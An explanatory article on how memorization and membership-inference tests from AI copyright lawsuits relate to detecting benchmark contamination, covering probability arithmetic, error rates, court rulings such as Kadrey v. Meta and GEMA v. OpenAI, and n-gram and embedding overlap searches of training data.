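# Using memorization tests from copyright litigation to detect benchmark contamination

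## Two questions about what a model was trained on

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, called the training data, and usually keeps that data private. Outsiders therefore have to infer whether the data includes a particular text, often from the model's behavior alone.

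Copyright plaintiffs and AI evaluators both have strong reasons to find out what a model was trained on. Authors and publishers who sue AI companies for infringement want to show that a model has memorized their work closely enough to reproduce it. Evaluators, who measure what models can do, worry about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers, exact or closely reworded, in a model's training data, and it can turn a test of ability into a test of recall. The two groups now use much the same tools, but evidence that serves one well can be nearly useless to the other, because plaintiffs need to support a claim about a text and a model, while evaluators need to support a claim about a score.

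### How a model assigns a probability to a text

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any stretch of text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To get the probability of a whole passage, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place:

P(passage | opening) = P(token 1 | opening) × P(token 2 | opening, token 1) × …

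These products shrink fast. In an example from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025), every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, but the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%.

Researchers therefore work with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of these numbers, which they can add instead of multiplying. A token with a probability of 100% has a log-probability of 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values. At 90%, the log-probability is about −0.105. Fifty such values sum to about −5.27, and raising e to that power gives back the 0.5%. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives an average that makes long and short texts comparable. Training raises this average for the texts in the training data, which is why a trace of them might remain in the model.

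To produce text, the program must also choose a token at each step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt yields the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often from only the k most probable candidates (top-k sampling). If every token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 51%, greedy decoding prints the passage on every run, while sampling from the full vocabulary prints it about twice in a quadrillion runs.

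### Exposure, memorization, extraction and score inflation

Someone who says that a model "has seen" a text may be making any of four claims, whether the text is the novel *The Da Vinci Code* or MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition mathematics problems.

The weakest condition is exposure, which means that the text was in the training data, whether or not it left a trace in the model. A text in the training data is called a member, and any other text is a non-member.

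A model has memorized a training text when it encodes that specific text, as shown by its giving the text a higher probability than the text's predictability explains. A model can also give a high probability to predictable text it never saw. Problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) reports that models supplied such endings for problems published after their training. To measure predictability, a tester needs to run the same procedure on matched controls, which are texts of the same kind, length and style that are known to be absent from the training data.

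Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a memorized text. The standard test is verbatim completion, in which the tester gives the model the start of a text (the prefix) and checks whether it reproduces the rest (the suffix) word for word. Score inflation is the part of a benchmark score that comes from exposure to the benchmark rather than from the ability it is meant to measure. It has no counterpart for *The Da Vinci Code*, because the novel isn't used to grade models.

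Proving one of these claims does not prove the next, because each can be true when the next is false.

Exposure often leaves no detectable memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on books known to be in its training data, using a later book by the same author as the control for each. Only one passage from *Killer Instinct* scored above the control's ceiling. The same researchers prompted OLMo 2 32B with the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its public training data. Under greedy decoding, it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 0.74% of cases. Anand searched the OLMo 2 training corpus for 15-word stretches of problems from the MATH-500 benchmark and found them for 183 of the 346 problems long enough to check. Yet the completions of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, did not track which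 problems had appeared there. This last result is weaker evidence, because Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark matches from part of its training data.

Memorized text may be practically impossible to extract. Using the same comparison with a control book, Cooper and colleagues concluded that Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book consists of passages that the model would have at least a 95% chance of printing verbatim within 100,000 attempts. The rest of the memorized text has probabilities far higher than those of comparable unseen prose, but still very small. A passage with probability 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for the same 95% chance. Such text may be good evidence for a plaintiff who argues that the model itself contains a copy, but it is poor evidence for one who complains of copies in the model's output.

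Evaluators most often take for granted the step from extraction to score inflation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, against 3.8% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the related model Qwen2.5-7B restored the rest of the question, about perfect powers and 2²⁴, and gave the correct answer, 7. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on the question, but it is much less clear whether that training inflated its score, because a model that has restored a question may then solve it by ordinary means, and would have solved it anyway when given the full text.

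Controlled experiments confirm that the gap is real. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained BERT, an early language model, on data that included labeled test items. In one setting the model was 15 percentage points better at predicting the labels of items it had seen than those of unseen items, but after the usual further training for the task, its advantage on the seen items was under one point. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted between 1 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, the source of MATH-500, in the training data of small models. Even one copy made the test text markedly more probable, but scores stayed near the uncontaminated baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped at around 100. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the thresholds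 may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger, but it is still informative that the text becomes more probable well before the score moves.

Sometimes a model recites so much of a benchmark that some inflation of its score is hard to doubt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that a base model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with answers and without having been shown those items. Marking every recited item wrong cut the model's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55. This 16.6-point drop does not measure the inflation, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items unaided.

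A benchmark score can also be inflated when no benchmark text can be extracted from the model. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included reworded equivalents of benchmark items at a rate of 4 in 10,000, their estimate for real training data. Scores on a reasoning benchmark rose by 10 to 11 points, and the rise appeared on items whose equivalents the models had never seen. A verbatim completion test is unlikely to detect this kind of contamination. Failing to extract benchmark text therefore doesn't show that a score is free of inflation, even though a similar failure would considerably weaken a plaintiff's copyright case.

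### How the two fields grew up

Research on extraction from large models began as research on privacy. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used OpenAI's GPT-2 to test the common view at the time that a model trained for only a few passes over a huge collection would not retain individual documents. They generated a large quantity of text with GPT-2 and selected passages with abnormally high probability. Most of their rankings judged this by comparison with a second model or some other yardstick. Of 1,800 candidates, more than 600 were verbatim training text, which GPT-2's creators helped to confirm.

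Copyright holders began suing makers of generative AI in large numbers in 2023, which brought research on memorization a new audience. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than one hundred pending suits. The suits also changed the research question. Privacy researchers had mostly reported average extraction rates over random samples, but a copyright claim concerns a specific work, so Cooper and colleagues measured 200 books one at a time in 14 models. Most models had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely.

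Benchmark checking began with developers searching their own training data. OpenAI planned to remove benchmark text before training GPT-3, but a bug left some of it in and retraining would have cost too much, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI instead flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training data and scored the model again on the remaining items. A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half their items flagged, but most scores barely changed. Other developers ran similar overlap checks. Outsiders could not see the training data, so they tested model behavior instead. By early 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 50 detection techniques.

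Membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behavior whether a given text was in its training data, is part of both histories. *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2026) surveys it together with contamination detection and notes that the two areas "have often been studied in isolation". The survey's definitions show how close the two problems are and how they differ. A single text is exposed if it, or something sufficiently like it, was in the training data, and a dataset is exposed if at least one of its items was. One leaked problem out of 500 is therefore enough to make MATH-500 exposed, so knowing only that the benchmark is exposed is of almost no use to someone interpreting a score. The share of exposed items, which the survey also defines, is more useful.

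### Counting errors

Every one of these tests makes mistakes, and the two fields have lately converged on how to count them. Suppose a tester runs membership inference on 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are members:

| | Flagged as member | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Members | 38 | 962 | 1,000 |
| Non-members | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, here 38 out of 1,000, or 3.8%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags, 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. That sounds respectable. But of the 128 flagged texts only 38 are members, so a flag is right about 30% of the time. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, give the general formula for this last figure, the precision. If p is the share of members among the texts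 tested,

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the same test would be right 79% of the time. When members are rare, false alarms swamp the genuine hits.

The two rates in the table come from a real experiment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, using a coin flip to choose which document from each matched pair to include. They compared the resulting model with a twin that had not been trained on those documents. This twin is a better reference than any outsider will have, yet they identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once, at a 1% false-positive rate.

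Yet the same test looks decent by another common measure, the AUC. A test usually produces a score, and the tester chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold gives the ROC curve. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) defines the AUC, the area under this curve, as a measure of strength that depends on no single threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. Banaei and colleagues obtained 0.767. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it hides how a test performs at the strict thresholds used to make accusations. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) therefore argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*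 for reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, 0.1% or less.

A p-value expresses the strength of a single result as the probability of a score at least that high if the text were a non-member. With N matched controls, Cooper and colleagues compute it by counting the controls that score at least as high as the text under test, adding one, and dividing by N + 1. If none of 99 controls reaches the score of a suspect problem, the p-value is 1/100. The chance that the problem was in the training data also depends on how common members are, as the table shows, so it is not necessarily 99%.

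A test's power is its chance of detecting contamination of a given size when it is present. A "clean" result from a low-power test is only weak evidence that there is no contamination. Pooling evidence from many texts raises power greatly. Dataset inference does this by combining weak membership signals to test whether a whole collection was in the training data. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate, given a close reference model and non-members from the same domain. An evaluator with 500 problems can therefore get much higher power than a novelist with one book, provided that comparable unseen problems exist.

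### Three levels of access

How much of this a tester can do depends on what they can see. Surveys sort the methods into black-box, gray-box and white-box, but define "white-box" differently. Ravaut and colleagues use it only for access to the model's weights (its parameters) and treat known training data separately. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) also counts access to the training data as white-box. It is simpler to ask whether the tester can see the text a model outputs, the probabilities it assigns to tokens, or the training data itself.

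Many commercial services return only text, but a tester can still run verbatim completion on them and count the matches. A suffix with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in a thousand sampled attempts, so a dozen failures are almost no evidence against memorization. Before publishing a text, an author can make detection easier by inserting a canary, a unique string that reveals training on that document if a model later reproduces it.

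Cooper and colleagues use token probabilities to compute the exact probability that a model will produce a given suffix. This takes one pass through the model and no sampling, so it can measure probabilities too small to detect by repeated prompting. Most membership inference on language models also needs token probabilities. Anyone can obtain them for an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has released for download.

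When a developer publishes the training data or a court orders access to it, the data can be searched directly. A match shows that the training data contained the matching words, but it can mislead about whether the data contained the rest of a benchmark item. The GPT-3 check flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading-comprehension benchmarks. In every overlap the researchers inspected by hand, the training data contained the source passage but not the benchmark's questions and answers.

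## What courts have asked memorization evidence to prove

A copyright plaintiff can claim that an AI developer copied a text while gathering and using training data, in the weights of the finished model, or in the text the model produces for users, and each claim needs different evidence. To prove copying during training, the plaintiff needs records of what the developer downloaded, the training data itself, or an admission. To prove copying in the weights, the plaintiff needs evidence that the model has memorized the work. To prove copying in the output, the plaintiff needs outputs that a court can compare with the original.

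Developers have often conceded that they trained on plaintiffs' books, and judges have used extraction results to decide other questions, such as whether a model threatens book sales.

### How courts infer copying

Independent creation is a defense to copyright infringement, so if two poets write the same line without knowing each other's work, neither has infringed. Because plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of copying, American courts let them prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts are similar in ways that suggest copying. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant took a substantial amount of protected expression, as opposed to facts or ideas. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), a dispute over Cole Porter's songs, the federal appeals court in New York held that without evidence of access, the similarities must be so striking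 that they rule out independent creation.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, captures the logic:

odds of copying given the match = prior odds of copying × P(match | copied) / P(match | not copied)

Evidence of access raises the prior odds of copying, and a distinctive match multiplies those odds by more than a common one does. Suppose the evidence of access supports a 10% chance of copying, or odds of 1 to 9. If the match is 1,000 times as likely with copying as without it, the odds become 1,000 to 9, a probability of about 99%. If the match is a stock phrase that is only three times as likely with copying, the probability is 25%. Judges don't do this arithmetic, but it explains why proof of access isn't enough when the matching wording is commonplace.

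One case about AI training depended on this kind of inference. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search tool on questions written by a contractor's lawyers. Thomson Reuters alleged that the lawyers had copied Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. But a question and a headnote might also resemble each other because both drew on the same judgment. The trial judge therefore used the judgment, in effect, as a control, treating a question that looked more like the headnote than like the judgment as strong circumstantial evidence of copying. In 2025 he found that Ross had infringed more than 2,000 headnotes. The appeals court has also ruled against Ross, though it stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond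 Westlaw Content Fight*.

### Copying during training

Judge William Alsup needed no extraction tests to rule in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in June 2025. He relied on evidence of which books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites and which it had bought and scanned. The authors who sued contended that Anthropic's models retained compressed copies of their books. Alsup assumed this was true and still held that the training was fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The authors had not alleged that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave users infringing copies. Alsup refused to excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic kept in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, as PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) recounts. Lemley and Cooper write that, in training cases generally,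 defendants concede that their training data contains a copy and defend it as fair use.

Meta made the same concession when thirteen authors sued it for training its Llama models on their books. Both sides still commissioned extraction tests, because fair use depends partly on the market for the original, and people might not buy a book that a model could reproduce. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California reported that Meta's expert used prompts designed to make models reproduce their training data and got no more than 50 tokens from any of the authors' books. The authors' expert reached 50 tokens in 60% of her tests on the Llama model most prone to reproducing text, but she conceded that Llama would not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books.

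Judge Vince Chhabria compared this with the Google Books case, in which an appeals court accepted a search tool that let users see snippets totaling up to 16% of a book. He concluded that the text Llama reproduced posed no meaningful threat to sales and granted Meta summary judgment (a ruling without trial) on the training claim.

The same numbers would have been powerful evidence that the model had been exposed to the text. A model that continues distinctive passages of a novel for 50 tokens in 60% of tests has almost certainly trained on the novel or on long quotations from it. An evaluator who got that result with distinctive benchmark items would hardly need more proof of exposure. Chhabria's finding covers only these authors' books, and results for other books can be very different, as Cooper and colleagues showed for *Harry Potter*.

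In the news publishers' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, which The New York Times began in December 2023, the parties still partly dispute which works were in the training data. The publishers assert rights in more than 10.8 million works, but OpenAI argues that the publishers' own experts place only 6.3 million of those in the data. According to PPC Land, The Times and the Daily News group of newspapers seek judgment on an article only if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They remove quotations first, so that articles don't match just because they quote the same speech. Under their proposal, a jury would decide about weaker matches.

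The 16-word condition resembles the 13-word rule that OpenAI used to screen GPT-3's benchmarks. The improvement is the 80% condition, which requires the match to cover most of the article. But only someone who can search the data can use such a rule, and the News Plaintiffs (2026) have asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search it.

### Copies in the output

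The Times supported its complaint with more than 100 pages of examples, known as Exhibit J, in which OpenAI's models reproduced Times articles. OpenAI replied in early 2024 that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts to get those results.

In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of New York considered a legal version of this objection. The publishers wanted to hold the companies liable for contributing to infringement by ChatGPT's users. The companies cited an older case in which a legal publisher lost because the only infringer it could identify was its own lawyer, who had produced the copy artificially. Judge Sidney Stein noted that the older case had reached summary judgment, where the parties have to produce evidence. On a motion to dismiss, he had to assume that the complaint's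 factual allegations were true. Exhibit J and the allegations of widely publicized infringement by users were enough to make the claim plausible at that stage. He did not decide whether the examples were typical.

By September 2026 the parties had far more evidence, including 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to produce. OpenAI summarized the evidence in two briefs, both titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), one in the news cases and the other in a case that book authors had brought. The figures below are OpenAI's account of both sides' tests.

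| Works | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News | OpenAI's expert searched 20 million conversations | 24 verbatim reproductions |
| News | OpenAI's expert sent over 9,400 adversarial prompts targeting 19 works | On average, 2.3% of the text |
| News | Experts for The Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis sent over 250 million prompts | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each |
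| Books | OpenAI's expert searched 20 million conversations | 14 verbatim or near-verbatim reproductions, the longest 122 words |
| Books | The authors searched 108 million conversations | 31 reproductions |
| Books | The authors' expert sent over 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of them book passages to continue | The longest ran to 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*, or 0.62% of the book |

OpenAI says that "no ordinary user would conceive of, let alone deploy" the adversarial prompts its own expert used. This is a fair point about market harm, since few people will cancel a subscription to extract articles that way, but it is a poor argument about memorization. The logs record what users happened to ask of a product that OpenAI has trained to refuse requests for copyrighted text and equipped with an output filter. A model could memorize much of a newspaper's archive and leave almost no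 trace of it in them.

The choice of denominator also matters. The Times alone asserts claims over about six million articles, so a share just under 2.6% could still mean more than 100,000 partly reproduced articles. Likewise, 1,899 consecutive words are a tiny part of a very long novel, but a match that long could not be due to chance.

The publishers filed their opposition in October, arguing that the companies copied whole articles and bear the burden of proof on market harm (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). The parties were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

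Text can also infringe without being verbatim. In October 2025 Stein considered two ChatGPT responses about George R. R. Martin's novels similar enough to the books to let the authors pursue their claim about outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). Six months earlier he had dismissed a claim over ChatGPT's abridgments of investigative journalism. The difference makes more sense given that Martin invented the events in his books, while reporters do not own the facts they report.

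### A copy in the weights

A German court has gone furthest in treating a model itself as a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that both the lyrics memorized in the model and the lyrics in its output were reproductions under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). The court accepted that an exception for text and data mining covers copies made while preparing training data, but did not extend it to the training itself.

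GEMA's technical evidence was simple, with prompts such as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?", according to Chambers and Partners' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*. The court relied on computer science research to accept that training text can persist in a model's parameters, and it did not require GEMA to locate the lyrics in the model. The judges also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex, according to a court press release quoted in HODL FM's *ChatGPT violated German authors' rights*. This is essentially the striking-similarity argument, with the advantage that the court treated the lyrics as part of the training data.

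The simplicity of the prompts also helped persuade the court that OpenAI, rather than the user, was liable for the output, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*. A user who pastes in half a song and asks for the rest contributes more to the result. Because the prompts in this case supplied little more than a title, they were also good evidence of memorization.

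Matched controls could have strengthened the court's reasoning about coincidence. Asking the models in the same way for the lyrics of comparable songs released after their training would have measured how often coincidence produces a match. Evaluators should do this routinely, and there is no obvious reason a plaintiff's expert couldn't. OpenAI's appeal was pending in September 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

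A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. Getty Images, which sued the developer, Stability AI, had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It had abandoned its claims about training and outputs by trial, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. That left a claim that Stability AI had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model.

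Getty did not try to prove that the model's weights contained its pictures. It argued that it didn't need to, because making the model would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done so in Britain. The court rejected this argument and held that an infringing copy must actually be a copy (Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*). Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*), and the appeal was pending in May 2026.

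The two rulings don't necessarily conflict, because the courts had very different evidence. The Munich judges could compare lyrics produced by the model with the originals, whereas Getty's legal argument in London was meant to make such a comparison unnecessary. The London decision therefore leaves open how an English court would rule on a model that reproduces a song's lyrics on request.

American courts have not yet decided whether memorized text in a model's weights counts as a copy. They have rejected the broader theory that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything it trained on. Judge Chhabria called this theory nonsensical in an earlier ruling in the Meta case, according to Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta*.

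Lemley and Cooper predict that courts applying current law will take a functional approach, and will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. The Copyright Act gives this some support, because it defines copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", including with the aid of a machine. Lemley and Cooper find this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented defendants in several AI cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but had no clients as of July 2026.

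How much of a book a court would find copied in a model depends heavily on what "straightforward" means. Even with 100,000 attempts per passage, only a small part of what Llama 3.1 70B memorized of *The Da Vinci Code* is practical to extract, and a court that allowed only a handful of attempts would presumably find a copy of even less. If filters stop a company's chatbot from reciting a book that the unfiltered model would readily recite, the court must also decide whether to judge the chatbot or the model.

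Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann made a serious case for the opposite view in *The Files Are in the Computer* (2025). They argued that memorization happens during training, and that a recited passage is evidence of a copy the model already contains. On this view, how hard it is to extract a passage affects how easily a plaintiff can prove that the copy exists, but not whether it exists. The Munich court came close to this position when it accepted that numerical probability values can fix a work in a model. But it also gave great weight to how easily users could retrieve the lyrics, so it might well have reached the same result under a functional test.

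OpenAI denies that models store any excerpts of their training data. But its brief in the authors' case accepts that models can encode specific text sequences that recur often in the data, so the disagreement is largely about the legal meaning of storage.

### What an evaluator must prove instead

One copied article can support a lawsuit, so The Times could fill Exhibit J with its best examples. An evaluator needs to know what share of the benchmark leaked, so they must test every item or a random sample and report both hits and failures.

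Benchmark items are also short. In MATH-500, 154 problems were too short for Anand's 15-word search, so none could satisfy the publishers' 16-word condition. The 80% condition would work badly on reading-comprehension benchmarks, because the passage may supply more than 80% of an item's words. Training data could then meet the condition without containing the question or the answer, as in the GPT-3 overlaps that OpenAI inspected. Such a match might support a copyright claim by the passage's owner, but it would give an evaluator almost no evidence of contamination. Since a short match can easily be a coincidence, evaluators usually have to combine evidence from many items, whereas a novelist might rely on one long passage.

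Rewording can defeat a copyright claim, because anyone may restate facts and ideas in new words, but it may not protect a benchmark. If a training document changes the names and numbers in a mathematics problem but works through the same solution, a model can learn from it how to answer the original. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, reworded items raised scores without verbatim copies. Evaluators therefore need to judge leaks by what they reveal about the answer, whether or not they keep the wording.

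The most damaging leak may be of text that copyright doesn't protect. A number such as 7 can't be copyrighted, and a list of the correct letters in a multiple-choice test contains little or no creative expression. But a model that has memorized such a list could get full marks without any of the ability the test is meant to measure.

Independent creation is also the most natural explanation when a model's answer matches the benchmark's. A model that answers 7 may have remembered the answer or worked it out, as the benchmark intends. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of memorization. The evaluator needs evidence that problem-solving is unlikely to produce, such as the exact wording of the rest of a question or a mistake that appears only in the published answer key. Copyright plaintiffs have long relied on shared mistakes for the same reason, since two independent mapmakers are unlikely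 to invent the same nonexistent street. Benchmark creators would benefit from recording any errors they find in their answer keys before publishing corrections.

In other respects the evaluator's task is easier. The prompt doesn't have to be one an ordinary user would write, as long as it doesn't give away the answer and unseen controls go through the same procedure. The evaluator also has no counterpart to fair use to consider, so it doesn't matter whether the developer had a good purpose for training on the benchmark. It doesn't matter whether the developer did so deliberately either, because an accidental leak can inflate a score just as much.

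Evaluators have to prove that exposure to a benchmark affected the model's score. In *Kadrey*, the authors who sued Meta lost in the US District Court for the Northern District of California even though Meta conceded that it had copied their books, largely because they had no evidence of harm to their market. Judge Chhabria thought they might have won by showing that AI-written books would flood that market, but they presented no such evidence. An evaluator who proves only exposure has a similar gap, and can fill it only by estimating what the model would have scored without the leak.

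## Searching the training data directly

Anyone who can search a model's training data should do so before testing its behavior. A long match in the data is direct evidence of exposure, while behavioral tests provide only indirect evidence and are often wrong. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading statistical methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. They concluded that open records of where training data came from remain the most reliable basis for claims about a benchmark.

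### How an overlap check works

The usual search is an n-gram overlap check, which measures how much of a benchmark item appears in the training data in n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters.

The tester starts by normalizing both texts, usually by putting them in lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, so that formatting differences don't hide a match. The tester then chooses the length of the run, called the window. Developers have never agreed on a window. Ravaut and colleagues list 8 words for GPT-2, 13 words for GPT-3, 50 characters for GPT-4 and 8 tokens for Llama 3.

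Reading through terabytes of text for every window would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. One kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All the occurrences of a phrase then sit next to each other, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary, and a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. But the list takes up several times as much space as the corpus. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index related to the suffix array that takes up 44% as much space as the text. They indexed 46 terabytes, most of it web text, in 50 days on a single server, and the tool can count a phrase's occurrences in seconds.

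Finally, the tester decides how much of an item has to match. GPT-3's developers flagged an item if a single window matched, while the developers of PaLM, a Google model, required 70% of its windows to match. Xu and colleagues calculate

share matched = windows of the item found in the corpus / all windows of the item

using 50-character windows that start at each word. They call an item clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

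An item from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, shows how much these choices matter. It begins "Increasing the credit period from 30 to 60 days" and asks what would happen if a company did this because its competitors had. Xu and colleagues found a web page with the whole item and its answer. The wording is the same except that the page labels the options A to D, while the benchmark labels them 0 to 3. If each label counts as a word, the item has 48 words. The first 25 words match, and the labels split the rest into matching runs of 7, 6, 4 and 2 words.

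| Window | Windows that match | Share matched |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 words | 26 of 44 | 59% |
| 8 words | 18 of 41 | 44% |
| 13 words | 13 of 36 | 36% |
| 25 words | 1 of 24 | 4% |
| 30 words | 0 of 19 | 0% |

Changing four labels is enough to hide a complete copy from a 30-word window. PaLM's rule, which used 8-word windows, would also miss the copy, while GPT-3's rule would catch it. Removing the labels during normalization would raise every row to 100%, but no tester can anticipate every edit.

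Short windows produce chance matches. One of this item's five-word windows is "by all of our competitors", which could appear in any business article. Mathematics benchmarks also have stock phrases. Anand counted 6,519 occurrences of "Express your answer as a common fraction" in OLMo 2's training data. With a seven-word window, a rule that requires only one match would flag every problem that ends with this phrase.

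Whatever the matching rule, the tester should read the matching documents. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items they found in DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte filtered web corpus. In 83% of cases, the corpus contained both the question and the correct answer in the benchmark's own form, and in 11% it contained only the question. About 1% were false alarms caused by very short questions, such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a line of unrelated dialogue. In an unfiltered web crawl from January 2025, the share with only the question was 30%. A question without its answer is still contamination, but it gives less reason to suspect an inflated score.

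### MATH-500 in OLMo 2's training data

Anand searched for a 15-word window from the middle of each of 346 MATH-500 problems, avoiding stock openings and endings, and found matches for 183 (53%). The matched windows had a median of three occurrences. Of the 219 problems long enough to supply a 25-word window, 77 (35%) had a match.

The longer window leaves out 127 shorter problems and misses more of the edited copies, so the difference between 53% and 35% is not the rate of chance matches. A 25-word match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least 77 of the 500 problems (15%) were almost certainly at least partly in the data. The true number is probably much higher, since most 15-word matches from the middle of a problem are also unlikely to be coincidences. These figures don't show how often the data also contained the answer.

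Only 28 of the 15-word windows appeared in DCLM-baseline, so most of the exposure came from collections of mathematical text. Xu and colleagues searched the same web corpus for MATH-500 and classed 16 of the problems (3.2%) as dirty. The two counts differ at least partly because Anand required one 15-word match, while Xu and colleagues required 80% of a problem's windows to match. An overlap rate therefore means little unless the tester also states the window length, the threshold and the number of items too short to check.

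### Copies that word matching misses

An n-gram check can miss a paraphrased or translated question, and a search for a question's text will usually miss a solution published without the question. To measure the problem, Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data by meaning, covering all of the data from the later training stages and 1% of the much larger body of text used at the start. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and collected the closest matches for each benchmark item. They then used a language model to judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item.

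They found at least one such equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. They then checked how many of these pairs the usual filters would have caught. GPT-3's 13-word rule caught 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

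The CodeForces figure needs some caution because it depends heavily on a second, stronger model, which rechecked every pair the judge had accepted. The judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs, and at that rate it would produce several false alarms among 100 candidates for one problem.

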